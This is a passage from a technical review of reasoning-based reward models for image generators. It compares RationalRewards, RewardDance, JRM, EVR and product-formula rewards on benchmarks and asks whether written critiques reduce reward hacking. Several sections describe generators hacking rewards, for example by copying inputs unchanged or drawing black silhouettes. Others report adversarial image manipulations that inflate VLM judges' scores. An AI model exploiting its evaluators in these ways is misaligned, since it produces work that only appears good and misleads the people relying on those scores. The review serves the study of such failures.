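GPT-4o sometimes disagreed with the human choice, and Wang, Li and colleagues had to throw that reasoning away. Wang, Wei and colleagues instead give the teacher the human choice in advance. They began with 30,000 pairs of edited images and 50,000 pairs of generated ones, all with human preferences but no explanations. Their method has three steps:

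1. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the prompt, both images and the human choice. It compares the images on fidelity to the prompt, physical and visual quality, any requested lettering and, for edits, preservation of the original. For each aspect, it writes a justification and gives each image a score from 1 to 4.
2. The teacher then receives this comparison, called a rationale, without the human choice, and predicts which image people preferred. If the prediction is wrong, the researchers discard the rationale. About 72% pass.
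3. The student, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the remaining rationales without the human choice.

Wang, Wei and colleagues derive these steps from a variational bound, a lower limit on a quantity that is too hard to calculate directly. Let x be the prompt and images, y the human choice and z a rationale. The bound is

log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

The left side measures how well the student predicts the human choice. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every rationale the student could write. The first term on the right is high when the teacher's rationales lead to the correct choice, and the filter in step 2 is meant to raise it. The second term measures how much the teacher's rationales, written with access to the answer, differ from those the student would write without it. Step 3 reduces this difference.

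Suppose the teacher's rationales let the student predict the human choice with probability 0.9, so the first term is −0.105. If the KL divergence is 0.5, the bound is −0.605, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.55 for the correct choice. If training reduces the divergence to 0.1, this minimum rises to 0.81.

The bound measures only whether rationales predict the choice, not whether they are true. The published prompt for the filter in step 2 contains the user's instruction and the rationale, but no images. Wang, Wei and colleagues list invented details, such as a sunset that isn't there, among the common reasons for rejection. Without the images, however, the filter can catch an invented sunset only if it leads to the wrong choice, so a rationale passes if the teacher merely adds the sunset to its praise of the preferred image.

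Giving the teacher the answer may also train the student to make up plausible faults. The teacher may detect a slightly bent finger only because it has to explain why people rejected that image. The student is then trained to write the same criticism without that hint, even if it can't detect the bend.

### How accurate RationalRewards is

The next table gives pairwise accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) and GenAI-Bench. The direct-distillation control uses the same 8-billion-parameter student and the same amount of data, but the teacher writes its judgements without being given the human choice.

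| Model | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 59.4% | 61.7% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| The same, after direct distillation | 57.4% | 65.6% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| RationalRewards | 64.2% | 70.3% | 69.8% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher | 64.1% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 66.2% | 78.9% |

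RationalRewards matches or beats its teacher, a model four times its size, on all four tests. It can do this because the human choices contain information that the teacher doesn't have on its own. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe it as competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That fits its results on three of the tests, but it is six points behind on MMRB2's generated images.

The paper concludes from the control that structured rationales, and not just access to a larger teacher, produce the improvement. The control scores 6.8 points lower on MMRB2 generation and 17.3 points lower on GenAI-Bench editing. However, it also lacks the human choices, which could explain its lower scores. A better test of reasoning would be to train the same student on the same human choices without rationales.

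HPSv3 allows a rough version of that test, because Wang, Wei and colleagues also trained a version of RationalRewards from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM behind HPSv3. This version scored higher than HPSv3 on MMRB2 generation (62.3% to 60.2%) but lower on GenAI-Bench generation (66.4% to 70.8%), based on the HPSv3 scores listed in *Think Before You Score*. The clearer advantage here is that rationales reduce the need for human data, since RationalRewards needed about 50,000 pairs of generated images and HPSv3 needed more than a million comparisons.

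### From pairs to single images

Scoring images one at a time during generator training takes much less compute than comparing every pair in a group. But a reward model trained only on pairs often critiques single images badly, because it has learned to rely on a second image for comparison.

Scoring images one at a time is also harder than comparing them. *Think Before You Score* reports that GPT-5 agrees with people on 73.8% of the editing pairs in MMRB2 when it compares the images. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.9% when GPT-5 scores each image separately. Part of the gap may come from ties between coarse scores.

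To teach the student to score single images, Wang, Wei and colleagues show the teacher one image with the rationale from the earlier comparison. The teacher uses the rationale as a hint and scores the image from 1 to 4, with decimals, on each aspect. They instruct it not to mention the hint. The student then trains on the comparisons and about 98,000 of these single-image critiques.

Suppose the prompt asks for a baker beside a sign that reads "FRESH BREAD", and one word on the sign has a minor misspelling. The baker and the sign are both there, but one of the baker's hands is badly distorted. The critique might contain these scores:

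| Aspect | Observation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the prompt | The main elements are present, with a small error in the sign | 3.5 |
| Physical and visual quality | One hand has an impossible shape | 2.5 |
| Lettering | The words are legible, with one minor misspelling | 3.0 |
| Preservation of the original | Not applicable, because this isn't an edit | – |

The reward for training a generator is the unweighted average of the applicable scores, here 3.0. Correcting the hand could raise the second score to 3.5 and the reward to 3.33. The generator receives only this average, not the critique that identifies the fault. An image with a perfect hand and a worse sign could also earn 3.0, so a strength in one aspect can still make up for a fault in another.

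The variational bound doesn't cover this extra step, and Wang, Wei and colleagues name two ways it can fail. The teacher may rank two images correctly but score both too high. It may also judge an image partly by comparison with the other image in its original pair, so a slightly blurred photograph could get a high score because the other image was much worse. To limit these errors, the researchers give the teacher detailed descriptions of each score and tell it to judge each image independently, but they don't measure how often the errors remain.

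Written critiques also take time. RationalRewards takes about 0.4 seconds per image to write a critique and suggest a change to the prompt. At that rate, scoring the roughly 173,000 images in Ban, Hsu and colleagues' training run one after another would take about 19 hours. Scoring them in parallel is faster but uses more hardware. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' own generator training, 8 of the 16 GPUs ran the reward model.

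### Choosing the criteria first

RationalRewards applies the same few aspects to every image. *Think Before You Score* argues that the criteria should depend on the case, since a poster and a portrait can go wrong in different ways. Its Thinking Reward Model reads the prompt and image, writes a list of yes/no questions, answers them, summarises the answers for each broad aspect and gives a score. Kan and colleagues take a similar approach with their weighted criteria.

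The Thinking Reward Model learned this procedure from about 20,000 generated and 28,000 edited images. A teacher model provided the criteria and scores, which human experts reviewed. A second stage used about 4,000 pairs to teach it finer distinctions. The researchers first tried a reward based on the Bradley–Terry formula, but it pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale because a larger gap between the better and the worse image always earned more reward, even when the order was already right. Such extreme scores would be of little use for ranking several good images from one generator.

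Their replacement gives no extra reward for widening the gap once it is large enough. The model scores each image in a pair eight times. Each score for the better image earns 1 point if it exceeds the worse image's average by more than a margin m, and 0 otherwise. Each score for the worse image earns 1 point if it is below the better image's average by more than m, and 0 otherwise. For example, if m = 0.05 and the worse image averages 0.60, scores of 0.70 and 0.95 for the better image both earn 1 point.

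The first stage raised the model's accuracy on MMRB2 generation from 59.4% to 65.8%, and the second raised it to 67.9%. These figures exclude pairs that the model scored equally, so they may overstate its accuracy.

### RewardDance

*RewardDance* avoids most of the cost of writing by taking the reward from a single token. The VLM receives the prompt, two images and a list of criteria, followed by the question of whether the second image is better than the first. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes":

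reward = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions)

Image 1 is a reference, and image 2 is the one to be scored. This probability has a useful gradient, unlike a written answer, so the researchers could use it to train generators with ReFL.

The reward model also trains on explanations from a larger VLM, placed before the answer in some examples and after it in others. Generator training uses the answer-first format because it is faster. A VLM generates text in order, so an explanation that comes after "yes" can't change the probability of "yes". Any benefit from the explanations must come from having trained the reward model on them, as with UnifiedReward-Think's direct answers.

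The design has other drawbacks. The original generator has to make several candidate images for each prompt, and the reward model compares them to find a good reference. The reward also depends on the quality of that reference. If the generator improves until it almost always beats the reference, most rewards will be close to 1 and will hardly distinguish between the generator's images. The most accurate version of the reward model is also large, with 26 billion parameters. It reached 80.9% accuracy on comparisons from outside its training data, while the 1-billion-parameter version reached 69.1%.

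*RewardDance* argues that predicting a token suits a VLM better than adding an output layer for scores, because VLMs learn by predicting tokens. Su and colleagues tested a similar idea on single images by training a small VLM on human preferences, once with an added output layer and once using the probability of "yes" as the score. The second version kept most of its ability to read images but predicted human preferences about two points less accurately.

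Part of the lower accuracy may come from using the two "yes" probabilities as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the scores can differ by at most 1, and the formula can never predict a preference with more than 73% confidence. *RewardDance* avoids this limit in its main design, where the probability of "yes" is itself the predicted preference.

### Joint Reward Modeling

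Yang and colleagues remove written reasoning from scoring altogether. Their reward model for image editing, JRM, has one VLM with two outputs. One produces a score, and the other writes a critique. Training combines a loss for each:

loss = (1 − α)·(ranking loss) + α·(text loss)

The ranking loss teaches the model to give higher scores to the images people preferred. The text loss teaches it to reproduce critiques that GPT-5 wrote for 200,000 training samples, and α = 0.7 gives this loss the larger weight. Both losses change the shared VLM, so what the model learns from writing critiques can also affect its scores. When the model scores an image, it produces only the first output and uses the same amount of compute as an ordinary preference scorer.

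Yang and colleagues also trained versions with other kinds of text, keeping the images and preferences the same:

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2, editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Neutral descriptions of the edit | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques assigned to the wrong samples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques written without the assigned score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques written to explain the assigned score (JRM) | 85.1% | 69.3% |

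This comparison is the best controlled of the group, because the first row uses the same human preferences without written text. Critiques added 5.9 points on EditReward-Bench and 4.1 on MMRB2. Neutral descriptions, which don't judge quality, produced about half of each gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to notice what changed in the image.

The fourth row is also relevant to RationalRewards, whose method depends on giving the teacher the answer. In that row, hiding the score from GPT-5 lowered the result by only about one point. GPT-5 may need the answer less because it is a stronger judge than Qwen3-VL-32B, and the two methods also give the teacher different information.

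JRM lacks the main safeguard that Wang, Wei and colleagues claim for reasoning, because its score doesn't have to follow from a written justification. A developer can switch the text output back on to get a critique, but the critique doesn't affect the score and may not describe the features that produced it. *Z-Reward* trains a small model to reproduce the spread of scores that a larger model gives after reasoning. Like JRM, the small model scores images without writing anything.

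### Better vision without written reasoning

How much a VLM gains from writing out its reasoning when it judges may also depend on its size. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark of how well multimodal judges follow specific criteria, found that reasoning clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters. Two models with about 30 billion gained much less, and one of them became slightly worse at judging open-ended answers. *Multi-Crit* suggests that extra reasoning may amplify the biases of larger judges. UnifiedReward-Think and RationalRewards are small models, so their gains may not carry over to larger ones.

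Su and colleagues recovered much of the lost visual understanding without any reasoning. They first tried changing fewer of the VLM's weights in preference training, then averaging the trained weights with the original ones, but neither worked well. They then trained on about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs plus about 37,000 pairs that share one image and differ only in the caption. For example, a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate might come with one caption that gives the correct position and another that reverses it. The image's beauty can't help the model choose between the captions, so the model has to check the content.

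The resulting reward model has only about 2 billion parameters and gives a single-number score. It predicted 66.3% of human choices on ImageReward's test set, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, and was much better than HPSv3 at telling correct captions from incorrect ones. For errors such as miscounted or misplaced objects, suitable training pairs may therefore provide some of the benefit of written reasoning with much less computation. However, training on captions of this kind doesn't teach a model to recognise distorted hands or unrealistic shadows, which a written critique can cover.

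## Whether reasoning-based rewards reduce reward hacking

To test whether reasoning-based rewards resist hacking, it is better to train generators on them and judge the results by some other measure than to rely on the reward model's accuracy on fixed images. In the experiments so far, these rewards have often produced better generators than the alternatives. There is much weaker evidence that the written reasoning causes the improvement, and in one experiment a generator plainly hacked a judge that reasons.

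### Generators trained on RationalRewards

Wang, Wei and colleagues trained three text-to-image generators with DiffusionNFT and compared three rewards. The first, MultiReward, comes from Zheng and colleagues' work on DiffusionNFT and gives each image a single number. The second, Qwen3-VL-32B, is a general vision-language model that can write critiques but was not trained as a reward model. The third is the 8-billion-parameter version of RationalRewards.

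The table shows results on UniGenBench++, where a VLM checks how well images follow prompts in ten categories. The numbers in brackets are plain averages of the ten category scores.

| Training reward | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.97 (61.0) | 60.71 (60.7) | 78.36 (78.4) |
| MultiReward | 60.12 (60.1) | 62.55 (59.6) | 75.61 (75.6) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.53 (64.6) | 66.71 (62.7) | 80.17 (79.6) |
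| RationalRewards | 70.34 (67.9) | 70.56 (65.8) | 82.60 (81.1) |

The published overall score equals the category average for the untrained generators but is higher for seven of the nine trained ones, and the paper doesn't explain why. Using the category averages, RationalRewards improved FLUX.1-dev by 7.0 points instead of 9.4, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 5.1 instead of 9.9. RationalRewards still ranks first for every generator, so the main result holds, but the gains may be smaller than the published ones. The paper's text also gives 62.55 and 66.71 as FLUX.1-dev's scores under the other two rewards, but the table lists them as Stable Diffusion 3.5's scores.

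MultiReward raised the layout scores of all three generators but lowered their style scores by 9 to 12 points, which is typical of the damage reward hacking does. RationalRewards lowered the style score by 0.2 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and raised it by about 2 points for the other two. This is the most concrete sign in the benchmark that RationalRewards does less harm to qualities that a narrower reward neglects.

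However, training with RationalRewards lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's text-rendering score from 15.23 to 10.05, even though RationalRewards scores lettering as one of its aspects. MultiReward raised the score to 21.84. Stable Diffusion 3.5 rarely writes legible text, so perhaps most images in a group got the same low mark for lettering, and training reinforced images based on the other aspects. FLUX.1-dev, which started at 32.18, improved to 52.57.

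For image editing, the alternative was EditReward, a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained on human preferences and outputs a single score. Vision-language models judge both benchmarks, scoring ImgEdit out of 5 and GEdit-Bench out of 10.

| Training reward | FLUX.1 Kontext, ImgEdit | FLUX.1 Kontext, GEdit-Bench | Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
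| None | 3.52 | 6.51 | 4.27 | 7.56 |
| EditReward | 3.66 | 6.88 | 4.25 | 7.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.67 | 6.82 | 4.25 | 7.79 |
| RationalRewards | 3.84 | 7.37 | 4.38 | 8.29 |

RationalRewards also improved scores on PICA-Bench, which tests whether image edits are physically realistic. FLUX.1 Kontext's score rose from 41.07 to 44.25 and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 49.71 to 54.11, although both models got worse at refraction.

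### What explains the gains

Preference training may explain why RationalRewards beat Qwen3-VL-32B, a model four times its size. Both models can write critiques, but only RationalRewards learned from human choices. Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that a VLM without such training often gives quite different scores to images of similar quality, which adds noise to training.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. Isolating it would require a second reward model built from the same VLM, trained on the same human choices without critiques, and used to train the same generators. EditReward comes closest, but it was trained on different data and is less accurate than RationalRewards, at 67.2% against 70.3% on the editing pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2. A more accurate reward model should produce a better generator whether or not it reasons.

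The two middle rows of the editing table compare EditReward, which doesn't write anything, with Qwen3-VL-32B, which can reason. The generators trained on them did almost equally well in all four columns. The two reward models are also almost equally accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (67.2% and 67.3%), and Qwen3-VL-32B is clearly more accurate on two other editing tests. If reasoning itself gave strong protection against reward hacking, Qwen3-VL-32B should have produced better generators.

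Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniWorld-V2*, got similar improvements on ImgEdit without written reasoning. They ask an untrained VLM to score an edit from 0 to 5 and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the VLM gives each. If it gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the edit scores 4.4. Training on this reward, again with DiffusionNFT, raised FLUX.1 Kontext's ImgEdit score by 0.31, compared with 0.32 for RationalRewards. Qwen-Image-Edit gained 0.13 with this reward and 0.11 with RationalRewards. RationalRewards did better on GEdit-Bench, especially with Qwen-Image-Edit, where it raised the score by 0.73 and the simpler reward raised it by 0.22. The comparison is rough because the teams reported different starting scores and used different versions of Qwen-Image-Edit.

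Splitting one score into several could also account for part of the improvement. In *DDA-Thinker*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a coarse overall score with a set of yes/no questions as rewards. Training with the questions gave 40.0% accuracy on a benchmark of difficult edits, compared with 36.9% for the coarse score. However, they trained only a VLM that writes instructions for an image editor, not the editor itself, so the result is weak evidence of how an image generator would exploit either reward.

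### Evidence on hacking

Wang, Wei and colleagues support their claim about reward hacking mainly with training curves and sample images. When they trained Qwen-Image on single-number rewards, the reward kept rising while the pictures visibly got worse. With RationalRewards, the pictures stayed good, and the reward on held-out prompts rose together with the benchmark score. But the researchers didn't ask people to rate the trained generators' images. The VLMs that score images on the benchmarks may miss the same defects as RationalRewards, which is also a VLM.

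The runs may also have been too short to show hacking. The paper lists the training time per generator as about 384 GPU-hours in one place and about 16 in another, which is either a day or an hour on the 16 GPUs used. A run that ends while quality is still rising can't show where the decline would begin. Wang, Wei and colleagues also trained only LoRA weights, which limits how far the generator can move. A stronger test would continue until an independent measure fell, or compare the rewards after the generators had drifted equally far from their starting point.

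The choice of training prompts might also have helped RationalRewards. Wang, Wei and colleagues kept prompts for which the generator's first images scored below 3.0 out of 4 on RationalRewards. These prompts had the most room for improvement by RationalRewards' standards, but not necessarily by those of MultiReward or EditReward.

In *UniWorld-V2*, participants preferred the version of FLUX.1 Kontext trained with a VLM reward to the original, both for following instructions and for image quality. That reward involves no reasoning, so a reward doesn't need reasoning to produce improvements that people notice.

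### Larger reward models

*RewardDance* reports the most direct human-judged test of training reward models on explanations. The researchers trained a version of the image generator Seedream 3.0 using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, once with written explanations in the reward model's training data and once without. Human evaluators checked whether the images showed the main elements of 240 prompts. The alignment score was 81.6 without the explanations and 83.6 with them.

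This is stronger evidence for learning from explanations than for writing them at scoring time. *RewardDance* scores images before the model writes any reasons, so the protection that Wang, Wei and colleagues hope for can't have contributed.

Increasing the reward model's size had a larger effect on Seedream:

| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev, alignment score | Seedream 3.0, alignment score |
|---|---|---|
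| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The researchers go further and conclude that large reward models resist hacking, based on the variance of the rewards over a window of 1,000 training iterations. With the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models, this variance almost disappeared late in training, which they interpret as the generator settling on uniform, high-scoring images. With the 26-billion-parameter model, the variance stayed high.

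Reward variance is an ambiguous measure, however. If nearly every image gets a "yes" probability of 0.98, the variance is low whether the generator is exploiting the reward model or producing images that legitimately meet its standards. A noisy reward model would keep the variance high without preventing reward hacking. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' runs, the spread of RationalRewards' scores gradually shrank, which they present as healthy convergence. Because the other paper treats the same pattern as a warning, a further measure is needed to distinguish reward hacking from convergence.

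The alignment scores are better evidence that size helps, but they don't measure realism or variety, where much of the damage from reward hacking appears. Li, Liu and colleagues saw some of this damage when they used a 3-billion-parameter VLM as the reward and the edited images drifted away from the originals. A 7-billion-parameter VLM reduced the problem, and a 32-billion-parameter one kept its reward variance high throughout. None of these judges wrote out reasoning, so a larger judge can apparently reduce hacking without it.

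### When reasoning loses sight of the image

A VLM that writes a long analysis may rely more on its own text than on the image. If it writes early on that the lighting is natural and the object blends in well, it may then give a high score to match, even if the object is upside down.

*UniWorld-V2* contains a test often cited for this objection. Li, Liu and colleagues compared ways of scoring edits by how often they agreed with people:

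| Scoring method | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The score the VLM writes | 60.82% | 62.37% |
| Average of possible scores, weighted by probability | 74.74% | 63.40% |

Reasoning lowered agreement by 11 points in the second row but raised it slightly in the first. Hallucination alone should have lowered both. Another likely cause is that reasoning removes fine differences between scores. A VLM that answers immediately might give one edit 4.4 and another 4.2. If it first writes an analysis of each that clearly leads to a 4, almost all the probability moves to "4" and the two edits nearly tie. All the percentages are multiples of 1/194, which suggests a test of only about 200 comparisons, so the small gain in the first row could be chance.

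Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*, try to keep the benefits of reasoning and check its claims. They study edits that combine an object from one picture with a scene from another, such as putting a particular watch on a runner's wrist. Their reward, EVR, covers five aspects: the object, the scene, how well the two fit together, the instruction and overall quality. For each aspect, it works as follows:

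1. A VLM writes five short assessments and gives each a score from 1 to 5.
2. A verifier, which can be the same VLM, collects the factual claims and checks them against the images.
3. The verifier rejects assessments that the images don't support, and the remaining scores are averaged.

In the watch example, the generator put the watch on sideways, so the runner couldn't read it. Other scoring methods gave the edit between 4.4 and 5, with fluent praise for the lighting. EVR rejected the assessments that missed the problem and gave the edit a 3.

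Miao and colleagues then trained Qwen-Image-Edit with parts of the method removed or changed. The first four columns are scores out of 5, and the overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in training | Object preserved | Scene preserved | Object fits the scene | Instruction followed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 4.37 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 0.66 |
| All aspects judged together | 1.74 | 4.86 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.30 |
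| No written reasoning | 3.93 | 4.34 | 3.85 | 4.15 | 0.75 |
| No verifier | 4.10 | 4.27 | 3.99 | 4.17 | 0.77 |
| Evaluator that reasons at length | 3.86 | 4.29 | 3.81 | 4.05 | 0.74 |
| Full EVR | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.32 | 4.23 | 0.79 |

The second row is the clearest case here of a generator hacking a reasoning judge. When the VLM assessed all five aspects in one analysis, the generator learned to copy the background picture almost unchanged and ignore the requested edit. Miao and colleagues had found that long joint assessments tend to drift towards near-perfect scores on every aspect, so making the edit earned the generator little extra reward. Having the VLM write an analysis before scoring did not prevent this, but having it judge each aspect separately did.

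Short reasoning helped modestly, but an evaluator that reasoned at length did slightly worse than no reasoning. That evaluator was a different model, so length may not be the only reason. Qwen3-VL-8B supplied both the training reward and the scores in this table, which could favour the full method. With the stronger Qwen3.5-plus as judge, training on EVR gave an overall score of 0.68, compared with 0.66 without the verifier and 0.65 with the probability-weighted scores from *UniWorld-V2*.

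Twelve expert evaluators also gave 6,768 responses, preferring the EVR-trained generators to the two versions of Qwen-Image-Edit they came from in 65% and 67% of comparisons. This is good evidence that a reward with short, checked reasoning can bring real improvement. It doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because the evaluators didn't compare EVR with a reward without reasoning. The training runs were also short, at about 7,700 images each.

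Generating more assessments with a VLM does not eliminate hallucinations. Miao and colleagues found that a single assessment was valid 70% of the time, and that at least one of five was valid 89% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of five would have been valid 99.8% of the time. The VLM evidently repeats the same false observations, so its errors are partly systematic. A verifier can catch some of them because checking a specific claim is easier than making an open-ended assessment, but if the verifier is the same VLM, it may miss the same errors.

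Most of the evidence for the hallucination objection comes from VLMs that were not trained as judges. UnifiedReward-Think became much better at detecting hallucinations after reinforcement learning on comparisons with known answers, so the objection is strongest against simply prompting a VLM to think for longer. Little research has tested how well a trained reasoning model keeps its attention on the image while a generator optimises against it.

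### Whether the critique produces the score

The prompt templates for RationalRewards cast doubt on the other assumption behind reasoning-based rewards, that the model bases its score on its critique. When the model compares two images, it writes each justification before the scores. In generator training, however, it scores images one at a time, and the published templates for single images have it write the score for each aspect before the justification.

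In these templates, as in *RewardDance*, the model gives each score before justifying it, so the justification can't influence that score. In the earlier example of the baker with a distorted hand, the model would write 2.5 for physical quality before mentioning the hand. It does begin with a short account of the user's request, and its remarks on one aspect can still affect the scores for later aspects. Wang, Wei and colleagues propose that RationalRewards resists hacking because it has to justify each score before giving it, but if generator training used these templates, it didn't have to.

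The best evidence for RationalRewards' critiques comes from using them to revise prompts. RationalRewards examines a finished image and rewrites the prompt to correct its faults, and the generator then tries again. On PICA-Bench, this raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score from 49.71 to 55.65, while a tool that rewrites prompts without seeing the image raised it only to 50.97. FLUX.1 Kontext rose from 41.07 to 48.12 with critiques and to 45.28 with blind rewriting. The critiques therefore seem to contain real information about what is wrong with an image.

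A model can write a useful critique without basing its score on it. One could test whether the score depends on the critique by placing the critique first and editing it, for example by changing "the hand is distorted" to "the hand is natural". If the score stayed the same, the critique would have had little effect on it. EVR ties the two together more closely, because an assessment with unsupported claims loses its influence on the reward. But the verifier checks only the claims, not whether they justify a 3 or a 4.

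### Generators that learn to satisfy the critic

A generator can exploit a reward even when the critique behind it is faithful. It might learn to hide hands behind objects so there are no fingers to criticise, or to make simple scenes in which a VLM finds no faults. Virtual try-on generators did something similar when they blurred fabric under a reward based on pass/fail criteria.

Separate scores make some of these tricks harder, since a change that raises one score may lower another. Developers can also detect hacking by checking the critiques for praise of things that aren't in the images, but detection alone doesn't stop the update from reinforcing those images.

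*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) also tested attacks on VLM judges directly. Simple visual manipulations raised GPT-4o's average score in 67.65% of the combinations of subject and manipulation tested, and GPT-4o-mini's in 64.71%. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool, which casts some doubt on *RewardDance*'s claim that larger models are more resistant. Visible manipulations matter for training because a generator could discover them by trial and error.

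In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) altered 750 generated images too slightly for people to notice and scored them with six methods. Three of the methods ask the VLM for a rating, in some cases with a critique. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, average scores rose by about 9 to 14 points out of 100 under all six methods, while random noise changed them by less than 1 point. Asking for a rating or critique did not reliably protect against the alterations, although the older LLaVA-1.5 was harder to mislead when asked for one than when asked a single yes/no question.

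These attacks show that a weakness exists, but they don't show that ordinary training would exploit it. Wang, Pang and colleagues calculated the changes using a VLM's internals, whereas DiffusionNFT and GRPO receive only scores. The judges were also general-purpose VLMs, so a model trained on critiques, such as RationalRewards, might respond differently. *RewardDance* is more exposed to such patterns because it trains generators on the reward model's gradient.

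## Combining several rewards with checklists and vetoes

Training on several rewards can make hacking harder, but the outcome depends on which rewards developers choose and how they combine them into a single number. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, adding an object detector to HPS left the images saturated, while adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic.

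### Why a weighted sum favours the easiest reward

The clearest failure comes from image editing. Zhao and colleagues trained the editor Qwen-Image-Edit with DiffusionNFT. Their scorer, FIRM-Edit-8B, rated each edit for execution (whether it makes the requested change) and consistency (whether everything else stays the same). They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and at first gave them equal weight:

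reward = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency

The editor learned to return its input almost unchanged, because a copy gets the maximum consistency score. Following the instruction is harder and often alters other parts of the image.

The table scores three invented outputs for one instruction. The last column uses the formula that later replaced the sum, execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency).

| Output | Execution | Consistency | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Product formula |
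|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Real edit with side effects | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weaker edit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With equal weights, the copy scores higher than either edit, so training makes copying more likely. A perfect edit would score highest, at 1.00, but the editor can learn only from outputs it already produces. An edit beats a copy only if its execution score exceeds the consistency it loses, and few early attempts at a hard instruction will meet that condition.

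If the weight on execution is raised to 0.6, the better edit scores highest, but the copy still scores higher than the weaker edit. In practice, this change helped only partly, and the editor then preserved too little of the original.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in language models. When one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model often maximises that one, and even giving the others much larger weights may not prevent this.

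### Making one reward depend on another

Zhao and colleagues solved the problem by multiplying:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

Raising consistency by 0.1 now adds 0.04 × execution, so the editor gains from preserving the original only in proportion to how well it has made the edit. An unedited copy gains nothing from consistency. Raising execution by 0.1 adds between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on consistency.

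They compared the formulas on GEdit-Bench (out of 10) and ImgEdit (out of 5).

| Training reward | GEdit-Bench, semantic score | GEdit-Bench, visual quality | GEdit-Bench, overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Product formula | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

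In the run with equal weights, the model stopped editing photographs but had the best visual quality of any run, presumably because an untouched photograph has no editing artifacts. A developer who monitored only image quality would have chosen that model.

In the same ablation, a run with the kind of VLM reward used in *UniWorld-V2* scored only 4.06 on GEdit-Bench and 2.75 on ImgEdit, yet the same paper reports 7.76 and 4.48 for the *UniWorld-V2* version of Qwen-Image-Edit. The results evidently depend heavily on details of the set-up, so the exact gaps between formulas may not carry over to other training runs. The collapse under equal weights probably does carry over, because it is large and simple to explain.

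The product formula depends heavily on the execution score. If the judge mistakenly gives a copy 0.5 for execution, the product is 0.50, and the copy again outscores the real edit in the first table.

A strict condition can also leave a generator with nothing to learn from. If every edit in a group fails, all of them earn 0 and none has an advantage. *MT-EditFlow* (2026), which trains editors on several instructions in a row, reports that a strict version of its instruction-following reward did not give RL an effective signal. The paper uses a weighted sum of a reward for following instructions and a reward for consistency.

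More precise measures of consistency don't remove the incentive to copy. *MT-EditFlow* measures consistency only in the regions that should stay unchanged. *ProductConsistency* (Khanna, Yadav and Singh, 2026) compares a caption of the edited picture with a description of the original product, so the background can change freely. An unedited copy would still score very well on either measure. *PreserveReward* (2026) warns that consistency judges may overlook damage or penalise the change the user requested, and the second error strengthens the incentive to copy.

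*EditScore* (2025) takes the geometric mean of two scores, one for following the instruction while preserving the rest of the image and one for visual quality. This penalizes a low score more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.50, but their geometric mean is 0.30. Liu, Dong and colleagues count the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a set threshold. In their experiments with language models, this worked better than giving the harder reward a larger weight.

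### Black silhouettes

Zhao and colleagues first trained a text-to-image generator with a reward that measured only how well an image followed its prompt. This worked for detailed prompts, but for short prompts that only named objects, the generator began to draw the objects as black silhouettes. The scorer wasn't necessarily wrong, since a silhouette of a dog does satisfy the prompt "a dog", but the reward left out image quality.

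Their formula for generation has the same form as the one for editing:

reward = instruction following × (0.4 + 0.6 × quality)

A silhouette that scores 1 for following the prompt and 0 for quality now gets a reward of 0.40 instead of 1.00. An ordinary picture that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.70. Quality has the larger weight here because following a short prompt is easy.

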